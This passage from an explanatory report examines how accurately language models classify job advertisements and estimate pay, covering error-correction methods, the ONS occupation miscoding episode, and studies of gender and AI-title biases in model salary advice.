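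### How misclassification hides growth

Suppose 5% of advertisements are for accountants. A model finds 80% of these (its detection rate) and wrongly labels 2% of other advertisements as accountant jobs (its false positive rate). Out of 1,000 advertisements, it correctly labels 40 of the 50 accountant jobs and wrongly adds 19 of the other 950, so the measured share is 5.9%.

If the true share doubles to 10%, the model finds 80 of the 100 accountant jobs and wrongly counts 18 of the other 900, for a measured share of 9.8%. The measured share grows by only 66% because both totals include a nearly constant number of false positives. The table applies the same two rates to a rarer and a more common occupation.

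| True share | Measured share | Measured share after the true share doubles | Apparent growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 2.4% | 2.8% | 16% |
| 5% | 5.9% | 9.8% | 66% |
| 20% | 17.6% | 33.2% | 89% |

The distortion is worst for rare occupations, including the new ones that an early-warning system most needs to detect. In the top row, five out of every six advertisements that the model assigns to the occupation belong to other occupations.

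A detection rate of 80% may be too optimistic for four-digit codes. In an EU contest to classify 26,000 online advertisements, the best entry scored 0.58, and Tym and Żerebecki report in *Online job advertisements classification using encoder-like large langauge model* that a non-expert human scored the same. The measure depends on how far apart the chosen and correct codes are in ISCO's hierarchy, so it heavily penalises confusing accountants with bookkeeping clerks.

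The NLx tool that identifies tasks finds about 56% of the task statements in job advertisements, and about 85% of the statements it returns are correct. For every 100 task statements in the advertisements, it therefore returns about 66, of which about 56 are correct. Meisenbacher and colleagues deliberately chose a strict threshold to keep the data manageable and mostly correct.

### Correcting the totals

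If the two error rates are known, an analyst can recover the true share. The measured share is the sum of the cases found and the cases wrongly included:

measured share = detection rate × true share + false positive rate × (1 − true share)

Solving for the true share gives:

**true share = (measured share − false positive rate) / (detection rate − false positive rate)**

For the accountants, this is (5.9% − 2%) / (80% − 2%) = 5%. Epidemiologists use the same formula, called the Rogan–Gladen estimator, to correct disease counts for imperfect tests.

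The formula fails when the two rates are equal, because the model is then no more likely to apply the "accountant" label to accountants than to anyone else, and the denominator is zero. When the rates are close, dividing by their small difference magnifies errors in the inputs. The result can also be negative. For example, a measured share of 1.5% would give −0.6%.

In practice, the more common problem is that the analyst assumes the wrong error rate. If the true false positive rate is 3% but the analyst assumes 2%, the measured share is 6.85% and the "corrected" share is 6.2%, which is further from the truth than the uncorrected 5.9% in the original example. The false positive rate can also change when the model does not. If most of the advertisements misclassified as accountant jobs are for bookkeepers, a fall in bookkeeper advertisements will lower the rate. A full correction needs the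 rate at which each occupation is misclassified as each other one. For ISCO's 436 occupations, that is a table of 190,096 cells, and no hand-coded sample could fill most of them.

A simpler method has people code a random sample of the same advertisements. Suppose a model finds that 5.9% of a million advertisements are for accountants. Experts then code a random 2,000 and find 100 accountant jobs, while the model found 118 in the same sample. The model's share is 0.9 percentage points too high in the sample, so the analyst subtracts 0.9 from 5.9 to get 5.0%. This method needs no assumption about where the errors come from. Statisticians call it difference estimation, and a recent family of related methods is called prediction-powered inference.

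The model's contribution can be modest. With the error rates above, the margin of error is about 0.75 percentage points, compared with 0.96 using only the 2,000 expert codes. Hand-coding about 3,300 advertisements would give the same precision without a model. A more accurate model would save more work. A random sample of 2,000 advertisements might include only ten for a rare occupation, so it is better to oversample advertisements that the model assigns to that occupation and weight the results to correct for this. The method also assumes that the experts' codes are correct, although experts often disagree.

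A model that gives reliable probabilities can improve occupation totals without extra coding. Beręsewicz, Wydmuch and colleagues (2024), in *Multilingual hierarchical classification of job advertisements for job vacancy statistics*, built such a model for Polish advertisements and later extended it to 24 languages. Suppose each of 100 advertisements has a 60% chance of being for an accountant and a 40% chance of being for a bookkeeper. Choosing the more likely code each time gives 100 accountants and no bookkeepers, whereas adding up the probabilities gives 60 and 40. The model also makes the probabilities of narrow occupations add up to that of the broader group, so totals agree at every level. The accuracy of these totals depends on how well the probabilities are calibrated, which has to be checked on the advertisements being counted.

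Leaving out uncertain cases can distort the occupational shares. If nurses are easier to identify than office managers, for example, the nurses' share will be inflated. The Census Bureau's system avoids this because clerks code the cases that the machine does not. Leaving out uncertain cases can also make an accuracy test too easy. An earlier British method scored 91%, but Beręsewicz and colleagues point out that the test covered only 34% of the advertisements collected, because the ONS program used for comparison could not confidently label the rest.

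### When errors differ between places or groups

Applying one correction to a whole dataset can still leave comparisons within it wrong. Suppose 5% of job advertisements in each of two countries are for accountants, but the model finds 80% of these in one country's language and only 60% in the other's. With a false positive rate of 2% in both, the measured shares are 5.9% and 4.9%. Demand for accountants seems a sixth lower in the second country only because the model misses more of the advertisements there. Cedefop warns that misclassification may vary between countries, languages and years. Correcting for differences between countries would require a hand-coded sample from each, which is expensive for the smaller languages. Meisenbacher and colleagues give no confidence level for individual subgroups in their data, and warn that small ones can be especially noisy.

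The profiles in the résumé study do not state race or gender, so the researchers inferred both from names, with a test accuracy of 84% for race and 93% for gender. The race estimates are less accurate for Black and Asian names. Suppose that 50% of one group and 60% of another move up, but a fifth of the people assigned to the first group belong to the second. The first group's measured rate is then 52%, so the measured gap is eight points instead of ten.

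The researchers argue that such errors generally make real gaps look smaller, so their estimates for race are conservative. That holds if the errors are unrelated to people's careers. But Black graduates whose names the model wrongly classifies as white may differ from other Black graduates in family background or in how employers treat them. The errors could then make the estimated gap either too small or too large.

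### When the model or the data change

A change of model can look like a change in the labour market. Suppose an office replaces the model in the accountant example with one that finds 90% of accountant jobs and mislabels 1% of other jobs as accountant jobs. The true share stays at 5%, but the measured share falls from 5.9% to 5.45%. Someone reading the chart would see an apparent fall of about 8% in demand for accountants in the month of the upgrade.

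In April 2025, Lightcast changed how it assigns British occupation codes to job advertisements. According to its *Changes to UK SOC 2020 classification on UK job postings and profiles*, the company recoded all its past data to keep the series consistent and suggested that clients rerun their analyses, since it expected some shifts between occupations. Recoding avoids a sudden jump in the series, but analyses from before the change may no longer match the data. The notice cites an accuracy of close to 90% for Lightcast's own list of occupations, from which the company derives the British codes. Beręsewicz and colleagues had noted in 2024 that Lightcast disclosed neither its models nor their classification errors. Clients cannot correct the figures themselves without error rates for each occupation.

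An organisation that cannot recode everything can run the old and new models side by side for some months and publish the difference. This is harder with a commercial language model because the provider may change or withdraw it, so the ONS plans to test Survey Assist repeatedly on a fixed set of answers.

Breaks can also occur while the model stays the same. Meisenbacher and colleagues could identify the employer, and through it the industry, for about 75% of NLx advertisements from before data collection improved in 2018, and for nearly all later ones. Unadjusted counts by industry would therefore rise even if the number of advertisements did not. Advertisements also became noticeably easier to read after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, perhaps because recruiters began to write them with language models. A classifier tested on older advertisements may have different error rates on the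 newer ones.

### Shortage lists and training budgets

An error in British survey data, not caused by a language model, shows how miscoding can affect policy. From January 2021, the ONS coded occupations with a new edition of the British SOC, but its system mishandled some of the extra details that separate similar jobs. For example, the official index places a financial accountant in a coal mine in one of two occupations, depending only on whether the entry includes the word "qualified".

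The Office for National Statistics' *The impact of miscoding of occupational data* (2022) estimated that correcting miscoding would change the broadest, one-digit groups by between −0.2% and +0.3%. But at four digits, 209 of the 412 occupations were potentially highly affected, meaning that more than half of their cases were at risk of a wrong code, though most people in those occupations probably still had the right one. The ONS found no overall bias by age, sex, ethnicity or region. Miscoding therefore had little effect on headline figures, but it could affect British shortage lists, which use the four-digit codes.

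The Migration Advisory Committee recommends which occupations belong on the Shortage Occupation List, which makes it easier for employers to hire from abroad. In August 2022 the government asked it to review the list. In its *Letter to Home Office on SOL review and SOC 2020 issues* (2022), the committee said it had no confidence in the new data and recommended delaying the start. The alternative was to use the old edition of the Standard Occupational Classification (SOC), for which labour market data stopped at the end of 2020. Civil Service World reported that the review would miss the government's deadline of March 2023. After two postponements, the Office for National Statistics set the release of the corrected survey data for July 2023, according to its *Revision of miscoded occupational data in the ONS Labour Force Survey* (2023).

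The delay was an observed harm to employers and workers waiting for a decision, though it is unknown whether any occupation would have joined the list sooner without it. The ONS could search its index for the entries that had caused trouble. A language model has no such index, so an office would have to recode samples to find the affected occupations.

Job advertisements also inform British decisions about which occupations are in shortage. The Migration Advisory Committee's *Shortage Methodology review* (2023) lists online vacancies per 100 employees as one of four indicators, alongside pay, hours worked and the number of potential workers who are out of work. The vacancies come from a commercial database and the number of employees from a survey, so coding errors in either source can distort the indicator. If advertisements for an occupation are overcounted by 18%, as in the accountant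 example, and its employees are undercounted by 10%, the indicator is 31% too high.

Overestimating a labour shortage could lead a government to ease recruitment from abroad where local workers are available, or a college to open courses for jobs that do not exist. Students would then lose months or years to the training. Underestimating a shortage could leave a care home without staff and deny foreign care workers a visa route. Cedefop's high scores for occupations linked to vocational training could easily influence training budgets, although Cedefop has yet to validate them. Language models could cause these harms, but this has not yet been observed.

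In its July 2026 report, *Temporary Shortage List*, the Migration Advisory Committee treats no single indicator as decisive and combines the figures with evidence from employers and government departments, which offers some protection against errors. It reviewed 82 occupations, and EIN's *Migration Advisory Committee recommends 28 occupations for limited access* reports that the committee recommended 28 of them for an initial 18 months. The protection is weakest for small occupations. The committee removes figures based on fewer than 25 survey responses and relies more on what employers tell it, which favours occupations whose employers are organised enough to reply.

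## How accurate are pay estimates?

Language models extract pay almost perfectly when the text states it, but predict it poorly when it doesn't. On the VietJobs advertisements, the best model's error is only about 12% smaller than the error from using the overall average salary as the estimate for every job. Newer models are very good at looking up official averages, which is a different task. Much of what determines pay is missing from the text that a model receives, so stronger models will probably remove only part of the error.

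### Reading stated pay

WageExtract, which Meisenbacher and colleagues built to extract pay from American job advertisements, works in three steps. A small language model picks out the sentences that mention pay. A larger one marks the lowest and highest figures in those sentences, and a third classifies the figures as hourly, weekly, monthly or annual. For the Washington barista job, the tool returned a minimum of $20.00 an hour.

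The model that marks the figures has an F1 of 99.8% on its validation set. But it works only on sentences that the first model has selected, and that model's F1 is 96.8%. The later steps cannot recover pay statements that the first model misses, so the whole tool is probably somewhat less accurate than 99.8%. The researchers also used text patterns to find and label their examples before checking them by hand. Pay statements in a form that no pattern matched may therefore be missing from the test.

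Converting pay figures can introduce larger errors than reading them. WageExtract converts all pay to annual salaries and uses the midpoint of any range. At 40 hours a week for 52 weeks, $20 an hour becomes $41,600, but someone who works 25 hours a week would earn $26,000.

Before 2022, only 10 to 13% of the advertisements in this collection stated pay. The share reached 39.6% in May 2025, after several states passed pay transparency laws. Liberty Street Economics, the New York Federal Reserve's blog, reports a higher share, about 53% since January 2024, using Lightcast's data. The two collections cover different employers, and WageExtract may also miss some pay statements. By either count, around half of American advertisements still don't state pay. Advertisements in most of Europe are very likely to omit it, according to Hiring Lab (2026), the research arm of the job site Indeed.

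### The VietJobs pay experiment

Pham Dinh and colleagues gave each model only a job's title, contract type, location, required experience and country. The country cannot distinguish one Vietnamese job from another. The models did not see the job description, the employer's name or the required skills. The researchers compared each model's estimate with the advertised monthly pay.

The table gives the RMSE in millions of dong, with R² in brackets, for the six models that the researchers tested in every setting. For the last column, they also trained the models on a second collection, the Vietnam Jobs Dataset.

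| Model | Zero-shot | Few-shot | Fine-tuned on VietJobs | Fine-tuned on both datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-SEA-LION-v3-8B | 11.72 (0.07) | 10.65 (0.16) | 10.60 (0.17) | 10.24 (0.23) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.01 (−0.87) | 14.73 (−0.60) | 10.62 (0.17) | 10.31 (0.22) |
| SeaLLMs-v3-7B | 13.14 (−0.28) | 20.80 (−2.19) | 10.75 (0.15) | 10.48 (0.19) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 14.06 (−0.46) | 11.45 (0.03) | 11.47 (0.03) | 11.32 (0.06) |
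| Ministral-8B | 40.75 (−13.12) | 46.76 (−15.26) | 12.05 (−0.07) | 11.85 (−0.03) |
| Sailor2-8B | 13.74 (−3.29) | 11.25 (0.07) | 13.31 (−0.30) | 12.13 (−0.08) |

The paper reports no simple baseline, but its two measures imply one. R² compares a model's squared errors with those from always guessing the average, so the RMSE of that guess follows from a model's own scores:

RMSE of guessing the average = RMSE of the model / √(1 − R²)

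Quoting the average pay for every job would be almost as accurate as using the best model, and more accurate than using most of the zero-shot models. The error would be about 11.7 million dong (10.24 / √0.77), compared with 10.24 million for the best model.

Eight of the nine models with zero-shot pay scores have a negative R². Vistral, which was trained mainly on Vietnamese text, has an RMSE of 167 million dong, about 13 times the median salary. Errors of that size probably come from wrong units or misread answers. SEA-LION is the only model with a positive R², but its RMSE of 11.72 million dong is no better than guessing the average for the full test set. Its R² and RMSE can both be right only if they were calculated on a different set of advertisements, perhaps because the researchers dropped answers they could not read. Sailor2's zero-shot scores are even less consistent with the others,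 since they imply that guessing the average would give an RMSE of only 6.6 million dong. The zero-shot ranking of the models is therefore unreliable.

The best model's RMSE of 10.24 million dong is large relative to the median average salary of 13 million, but it overstates the typical error because squaring gives the largest errors most of the weight. Advertised pay in VietJobs ranges from 1 million to 500 million dong a month. The test set has about 3,400 advertisements with stated pay. If one of them offered 300 million and the model estimated 20 million, that error would account for more than a fifth of the model's total squared error. The median error would be more useful to a job seeker, but the paper does not report it.

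Pham Dinh and colleagues conclude that accuracy generally improves across five setups, from instructions alone to examples in the prompt, training on VietJobs, training on the Vietnam Jobs Dataset, and training on both. None of the six models follows this order on the VietJobs test set. For example, SeaLLMs did much worse with examples than without them, and SEA-LION did slightly worse after training on the Vietnam Jobs Dataset alone (10.70) than on VietJobs alone (10.60). Three of the six models do follow the order when the test includes advertisements from both datasets.

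All six models estimated pay more accurately when trained on both datasets than when trained on VietJobs alone, but for five of them the gain was below 0.4 million dong. Training SEA-LION on thousands of VietJobs advertisements lowered its RMSE by only 0.05 million dong compared with giving it a few examples in the prompt.

### Simpler methods and missing details

*Determinants of Starting Salaries for Filipino Graduates* (Aranes, Magpantay and colleagues, 2026) compared a language model with a simpler method on a similar task. The researchers used survey answers from 2,763 graduates in the Philippines to predict which of four pay bands each person's starting salary fell into. Each band held about a quarter of the graduates, so guessing would be right about 25% of the time.

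Logistic regression, a much older statistical method, predicted the correct pay band for 45.4% of graduates from the words in their job title and industry. A fine-tuned language model reached 47.7%, and a combination of the two reached 49.1%. The test group had only about 276 people, so the language model's lead over logistic regression is about six graduates and could easily be due to chance.

In an earlier round, the researchers replaced the words with official occupation and industry codes. The best accuracy was 43.1%, even though the models also received the graduate's gender, type of university and other details. Aranes and colleagues conclude that codes discard details that affect pay. The two rounds used different test groups, so the evidence is weak, but the conclusion is plausible because a junior and a senior accountant can share a code, with only the title to distinguish them.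 A developer who already has the original title should therefore give it to the pay model along with the code.

Aranes and colleagues attribute the low accuracy to missing information, such as the employer's size, the region and the graduate's experience, more than to the models. When they used broader pay bands, accuracy rose to 57.0% with three bands and 71.5% with two, but fewer bands also make guessing easier, and the lead over guessing stayed between 21 and 24 percentage points. The researchers could not test their explanation by adding the missing details, so it remains an inference.

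### How an AI job title raises the estimate

*Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* tested 11 larger and newer models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5. The researchers selected 2,004 records from American H-1B visa applications, half for AI jobs and half for other jobs. They matched the two halves by year, occupation code, state, industry and official wage level, then asked each model to estimate every salary.

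On average, the estimates were 11.03% above the official figure for AI jobs and 3.51% above it for the matched jobs. For all 11 models, the average estimate was higher relative to the official figure for AI jobs than for matched jobs, by 4.6 percentage points (Gemini 3.5 Flash) to 18.9 (DeepSeek-V4-Flash). These averages do not show how far off a typical estimate is, because overestimates and underestimates cancel out. For example, one estimate 30% too high and another 23% too low would average 3.5% too high.

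A second test isolated the effect of the job title. The researchers took 495 pairs, each with one AI job and one matched job, and had each model estimate pay for both jobs under both titles. The AI title raised the estimate by 10.17% on average, with the occupation code, location and all other details unchanged. The official pay figures for the AI jobs in these pairs were only 2.66% higher than for the matched jobs.

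The official figure is the "prevailing wage", a standard rate for the occupation, area and skill level that sets the minimum for employers who hire on these visas, not the salary the employer offered. Because the researchers matched jobs by occupation, state and level, the official figures for a pair would be similar even if the employer paid the AI specialist far more. Some of the apparent overestimate could therefore reflect a real difference in pay. The title's effect on the models is well established, since nothing else changed, but the study cannot show how much of the 10% is error. The visa files also record the pay employers reported, which would be a better benchmark.

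For someone choosing a career, a bias towards one field matters more than an error that affects all jobs equally. If every estimate is 5% too high, the ranking of jobs by pay doesn't change. But suppose a software developer who earns $120,000 is considering a $20,000 course in machine learning. If an AI job title raises pay by 10.17%, the developer would earn about $12,200 more a year and recover the cost in under two years, before tax. If it raises pay by 2.66%, the gain would be about $3,200 a year, and recovering the cost would take more than six years.

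The same models included AI in 61% of their lists when the researchers asked for the best careers, professions or industries. A student could easily get a recommendation to work in AI and an inflated salary figure in one conversation. The researchers ran all the models without web search, and with reasoning off or at a minimum where the settings allowed. A chatbot that looks up current pay might give different figures.

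### Looking up official averages

OpenAI's *ChatGPT and the price of work* (2026) reports that Americans send ChatGPT nearly 3 million messages a day about pay. The company tested GPT-5.4 on pay figures that the model could look up, asking for the 2024 national mean wage in each detailed occupation and telling it to use an official source. The average error was $101, or 0.1%, and 99.8% of the answers were within 10% of the official figure.

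This is close to perfect, but the US government publishes the correct answers, so the task is more like looking up pay than predicting it. A national mean is also a poor guide to pay for a single job. For the accountant in Columbus, it would not reflect the local labour market, the size of the family firm or the three years' experience. OpenAI acknowledges that the test does not cover local pay, particular employers, bonuses or experience, which are often what workers care about most. In its sample of messages about pay, 10.5% concerned an occupation or career in general, 18.5% a specific role and 11.0% a role at a specific company.

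OpenAI's announcement, *Equipping workers with insights about compensation* (2026), describes a test of national and metropolitan median wages, but the full report gives results only for national mean wages.

Independent tests of models that can search current pay data seem to be lacking. Companies that sell such data have published their own comparisons, but they profit if customers distrust chatbots. Payscale's *Using ChatGPT for benchmarking is a terrible idea* gives an example in which ChatGPT's figure was 9% above the company's market average, but one example is not enough to establish an error rate.

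Payscale also surveyed 1,000 employees. According to Fortune (2025), 18% got salary information from AI assistants, and 27% of those, or about 5% of all respondents, said it had inflated their expectations. Some of them may have been underpaid, in which case the higher expectations were justified.

### Estimates given as ranges

A range can show how uncertain a pay estimate is. Testing ranges requires measuring both how often they contain the actual pay and how wide they are. A range of 1 to 500 million dong would cover every job in VietJobs, but it would be too wide to be useful. An "80% range" should contain the actual pay for about 80 jobs in 100 and be as narrow as possible.

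A developer can build such a range from a model's past errors. Suppose that 80% of a model's estimates for jobs with known pay are within 6 million dong of the actual pay. If the model estimates 13 million for a new job, the range would be 7 to 19 million. The width should vary by occupation, because 6 million either way may be too wide for cleaners and too narrow for sales directors. This method assumes that new jobs resemble the ones used to measure the errors, but jobs with negotiable pay may not.

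Neither VietJobs nor the visa study tested ranges in this way. Pham Dinh and colleagues describe their task as predicting a salary range, but their models had to return a single figure. Ravio, another company that sells pay data, compared ChatGPT's salary ranges with its own and found ChatGPT's ranges for junior levels broadly plausible. The comparison does not show how often people's actual pay falls within ChatGPT's ranges.

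The pay range in a job advertisement describes what an employer might offer, not how uncertain a model is. A model could predict that range exactly and still be wrong about what the person hired will earn.

### Advertised pay and actual pay

A model could predict advertised pay perfectly and still misestimate what people earn. Batra, Michaud and Mongey (2023), in *Online Job Posts Contain Very Little Wage Information*, compared American job advertisements with official wage data. Advertised pay was 40% higher than the official figures in low-wage occupations and 20% lower in high-wage ones.

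Suppose official wages average $30,000 in one occupation and $100,000 in another. With gaps of this size, advertised pay would be about $42,000 and $80,000. A model trained on advertisements could match advertised pay exactly and still overestimate actual pay by $12,000 in the first occupation and underestimate it by $20,000 in the second. Someone using the model to decide whether to train for the better-paid occupation would see a gain of $38,000 a year instead of $70,000.

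Part of the difference may arise because advertisements are for new hires, while official wage figures also cover people with long service. This could explain why advertised pay is lower in high-wage occupations, where experience often brings large rises. It does not explain why advertised pay is higher in low-wage occupations, where the employers who state their pay may be those with the most attractive offers.

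Advertised pay ranges add uncertainty. In the same American data, they span 28% of their midpoint on average, which is about the width of a range from $32,000 to $42,000. A model that predicts the midpoint of that range, $37,000, would count as exactly right even if the person hired received $42,000.

*What do wages in online job postings tell us about wage growth?*, a study of the US, Britain and six other European countries, is more favourable to advertisements, finding that they compare well with official sources on wage levels. Both findings can be true, because advertised pay that is too high in some occupations and too low in others may still give a reasonable overall average. Advertisements may therefore be adequate for a statistical office that follows average pay, but they are a riskier basis for advising one person.

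Testing a model against actual pay would require linking job advertisements to wage records. *The Pay and Non-Pay Content of Job Ads* (Audoly, Bhuller and Reiremo, 2024) links Norwegian advertisements to measures of how attractive each employer is, derived from actual wages and moves between jobs. The paper does not test pay estimates from language models, but data of this kind would make such a test possible.

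### Missing and outdated pay

Researchers can score a model only on advertisements that state pay, and these differ from advertisements that do not. In early 2024, Hiring Lab (2024) found that under 30% of Canadian advertisements in fields such as finance, technology and engineering stated pay, compared with more than 60% in cleaning and security. A test on advertisements that state pay therefore gives too little weight to the professional jobs for which users most often lack a pay figure.

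An analyst can correct for this imbalance by giving the under-represented occupations more weight in the test. Differences between employers hiring for the same occupation are harder to correct for. Suppose accounting jobs with stated pay average 13 million dong a month, while otherwise similar jobs with negotiable pay average 16 million. A model trained only on the first group would estimate about 13 million for both. It could score very well on the test, but its estimates for the negotiable jobs would be 3 million too low on average. Nobody knows whether such a gap exists in VietJobs.

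Pay figures also go out of date. Advertised pay for salaried jobs in the US rose by 2.9% between the first quarters of 2025 and 2026, according to Hiring Lab (2026). At that rate, an estimate of $72,000 that was right two years ago should now be about $76,200. The error grows faster where inflation is high. The visa study's prompts named the year to estimate pay for, but a job seeker may not think to do so, and cannot tell from a bare figure which year it reflects.

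## Do pay estimates discriminate?

Language models usually suggest lower pay for a woman than for a man with the same job and qualifications. Several tests found a gap of between 1% and 3%, but one recent model advised women to ask for nearly $16,000 a year less than men. Researchers have not measured how much these gaps in the models' answers affect what people earn.

Most of the evidence comes from counterfactual tests, in which researchers change only a protected characteristic (a trait such as sex, ethnicity or age, on which the law forbids discrimination) and measure how the model's answer changes. Often they instead change a proxy, such as a first name, that indirectly reveals the trait. Group error tests compare a model's average error for different groups of real people, so the same model can pass one kind of test and fail the other.

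### Advice to job seekers

Born, Curhan and Bowles (2026), in *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles*, sent language models 86,000 requests for advice on negotiating a job offer. The first 6,000 were open-ended, like the questions that managers on executive courses had put to an AI negotiation coach. The imaginary candidates were marketing managers, IT managers and management consultants, aged 35 or 45, who stated their sex. The models recommended salaries that were $2,408 higher on average for men than for women, and men got the higher figure in all six combinations of job and age.

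The other 80,000 requests tested this result under stricter conditions, with preregistered hypotheses. Four models received 20,000 requests each, and only first names and pronouns indicated the candidate's sex. All four recommended higher salaries for men. The gap ranged from $1,594 for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B to $15,915 for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. The average was $5,820, but no model's gap was close to that. Since each model answered the same number of requests, the three other than Claude must average about $2,450. Born and colleagues put more weight on the gap's consistent direction than on its average size.

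The models also recommended different terms to women and men. In the open-ended advice, answers to women contained 80% of the mentions of childcare support, while answers to men contained 89% of the mentions of client engagement and 61% of those of shares or share options. In the second study, each model ranked the same 25 terms by priority. The odds of a higher ranking for remote or hybrid work were 2.3 times as high for women as for men, and the difference for parental leave was almost the same. The models ranked shares, relocation assistance and salary increases higher for men. Only wellness programmes showed no significant difference.

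None of the prompts mentioned children or a wish to work from home. Born and colleagues asked 500 American adults how strongly they associated each term with a traditional breadwinner or caregiver. The differences between the models' outputs for men and women correlated strongly with these ratings (0.71 in absolute value).

One defence of the models is that women may value flexibility more on average, so the advice predicts what the user wants. Born and colleagues reply that applying a group's average to a woman who hasn't stated her own preferences is statistical discrimination, even if the average is right. They also cite research in which the difference in preferences shrank once people saw what family-friendly terms cost them in long-term pay. The defence is weaker still for the salary figure. A person might accept less money to work from home, but that is no reason to ask for less before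 the employer has offered anything in return.

The study covers American jobs, English prompts and names typical of white Americans. Its figures apply to particular versions of the models, which developers update often.

### Earlier tests and a misleading example

*Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern* (Geiger, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study, found a much smaller gap. The researchers sent 395,200 prompts to four versions of ChatGPT, each asking for an opening salary figure for a recent graduate whom Google was hiring as a program manager near San Francisco. They varied the graduate's pronouns, university and field of study, and wrote half of the prompts as the graduate and half as the employer.

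When the graduate asked, all four versions recommended about $1,000 (1%) more for "he/him" than for "she/her". When the employer asked, no version showed a significant difference between "he" and "she". The two prompts are not quite equivalent, because the graduate stated pronouns in a separate sentence and the employer simply used them. Stating any pronouns could itself affect the recommendation, since one version recommended $3,936 more for graduates who gave "they/them" than for those who left the sentence out.

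Other details had much larger effects. On average, the models recommended between $4,321 and $22,907 more to the graduate than to the employer, depending on the version. Compared with naming no subject, a computer science degree raised the figure by about $6,000 and a history degree lowered it by about $12,600.

Sorokovikova, Eremenko and colleagues (2025) later tested models from several companies and a wider range of personal traits. In *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias*, they asked four models what salary a specialist in Denver should request, with the user first saying something such as "I am a female" or "I am a migrant". They repeated each prompt 30 times, for junior and senior jobs in five fields, and compared the answers for different sexes, ethnic groups and types of migrant, two at a time. The answers differed significantly in 111 of 400 comparisons (27.8%), when chance alone would produce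 about 20 at the usual 5% threshold. Only 40 of the 400 compared women with men, so the 27.8% does not measure sex discrimination.

Sorokovikova and colleagues then combined the traits with the highest and lowest average figures. A "male Asian expatriate" got significantly higher figures than a "female Hispanic refugee" in 35 of 40 comparisons. The researchers chose these two users for their extreme results, so the comparison shows how far the effects can add up but is weak evidence about a typical user. The same study found that such traits had almost no effect on how well models answered exam questions, so a developer who tested only general knowledge would have missed the differences in pay.

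Press coverage made the gap look far larger. The Next Web's *ChatGPT advises women to ask for lower salaries, study finds* (2025) led with one pair of answers, in which OpenAI's o3 model advised a woman to ask for $280,000 and a man with the same profile to ask for $400,000. TechRadar's *Salary advice from AI low-balls women and minorities, says new report* repeated the pair. But the published study did not include o3. The pair came from screenshots supplied by one of the study's authors, which show a single answer for each sex. A model whose answers ranged from $280,000 to $400,000 regardless of sex could produce this pair by chance.

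A blog post, Birchtree's *Another good study with questionable reporting on LLMs*, objected that the pair was far from typical of the study's results. The blogger put the same question to o3 once and got a higher figure for the woman, which, as the post acknowledges, is no better as evidence. In a second attempt, o3 was allowed to explain its answer and recommended that a woman start negotiating at 5 to 10% above a high local salary to offset the gender pay gap. Demanding a bare number, as most of these tests do, may change the advice. But it can't explain the whole gap between the figures for men and women, because Born and colleagues' open-ended prompts also produced one.

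### Estimates for recruiters

Other researchers have given models the employer's role. *Before a Human Reads the Name* turned each of 2,484 anonymised résumés into 12 versions, one for each combination of two genders and six ethnic groups, with the same work history, education and skills. Five models estimated a salary for every version, once as an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior HR expert. The average estimate was higher for the male versions in all ten combinations of model and role, by 0.98 to 2.82%. For GPT-4o-mini as an ordinary recruiter, the difference was $899.

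However, the versions differed in wording as well as name. A man might be "decisive" and a "technical lead", while the woman with the same career was "empathetic" and a "people manager". A follow-up with 300 résumés and four models varied the name and the wording separately. Masculine wording raised the estimate in all eight combinations of model and role, while a man's name, title and pronouns raised it in only four. Where the effect of name, title and pronouns was detectable, it accounted for between a third and three fifths of the whole gap.

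Wording may itself be a proxy for sex, even though an employer might defend the part of the difference that comes from it, since "technical lead" is informative about a candidate. The researchers point out that real letters of recommendation describe women in warmer and less assertive terms than men. If so, the model can receive different descriptions of two equally good candidates.

Differences between ethnic groups were less consistent across the models. They are also harder to interpret because each group's versions mentioned different affiliations. The clause for white candidates named a university alumni network, so a model may have responded to the network rather than to ethnicity.

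Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026), in *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, tested older models, including GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, on 120 résumés. The models were more willing to hire women, but most offered them lower pay than men. The largest gap was for consultants, where one model offered women 89 cents for every dollar it offered men. Across all industries, the gap was under 3 cents.

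These effects are small compared with the 10% that an AI job title added to estimates in *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*. But a 2% gap matters more than its size suggests if it always favours the same group, because it doesn't average out over a career as random errors might.

### Why invented workers earn the same

One large study seems to contradict these results. For *Generating the Modal Worker*, van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues (2026) had four models invent more than 1.5 million American workers in 41 occupations, each with a name, gender, ethnicity and salary. In the occupations the researchers could compare, official figures show a median pay gap of $7,592 in men's favour. The median gap was zero for three of the models and $750 for Gemini 2.5. Male software developers, for example, earn about $14,000 more than female ones, but three models gave both the same salary.

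van der Linden and colleagues conclude that the models treat salary largely as a property of the occupation. The evidence is thinner than 1.5 million profiles would suggest. Official figures allowed a comparison by sex in only 25 occupations, and the models often gave every worker in an occupation the same gender. That left between 11 and 24 occupations for each model.

The findings can both be true because the studies use different benchmarks. The advice studies compare a model with equal treatment, which would mean no pay gap between women and men, while the study of invented workers compares it with the labour market, where the gap is $7,592. A model that produces a $2,000 gap treats women and men unequally and also understates the gap in the labour market.

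Rounding can also hide a small gap. The models that Geiger and colleagues tested tended to give pay in steps of $5,000. Of 30 significant differences between pronouns in that study, 16 had a median difference of zero, although the averages differed. So a median of zero for the invented workers doesn't rule out a 1% gap in the averages.

The tasks also differ. A model asked to invent a typical nurse can use what nurses usually earn. A model advising someone on what salary to request must also judge how hard that person should bargain, and stereotypes about women and men can more easily influence that judgement. This explanation is plausible but untested, because none of these studies gave both tasks to the same models for the same jobs.

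### How bias enters an estimate

The simplest way for a trait such as gender to enter a pay estimate is for someone to state it. A developer may include it deliberately, as in the Philippine study of graduates' starting salaries, where some models received gender as an input. Users also state traits in conversation. Sorokovikova and colleagues warn that an assistant with a memory may have stored a user's sex or origin from earlier chats, so the user need not mention either when asking about pay.

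Removing a stated trait such as gender from a candidate's details still leaves proxies for it, including the candidate's first name. Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse (2026), in *Name-Bias in Large Language Models*, had small models choose which of two first names best fitted a sentence, and found that the choice depended on the names' associations with gender, age and race. Their test did not involve pay, but they cite a 2024 experiment in which salary recommendations for equally qualified candidates varied by up to 5% with the race and gender suggested by their first names.

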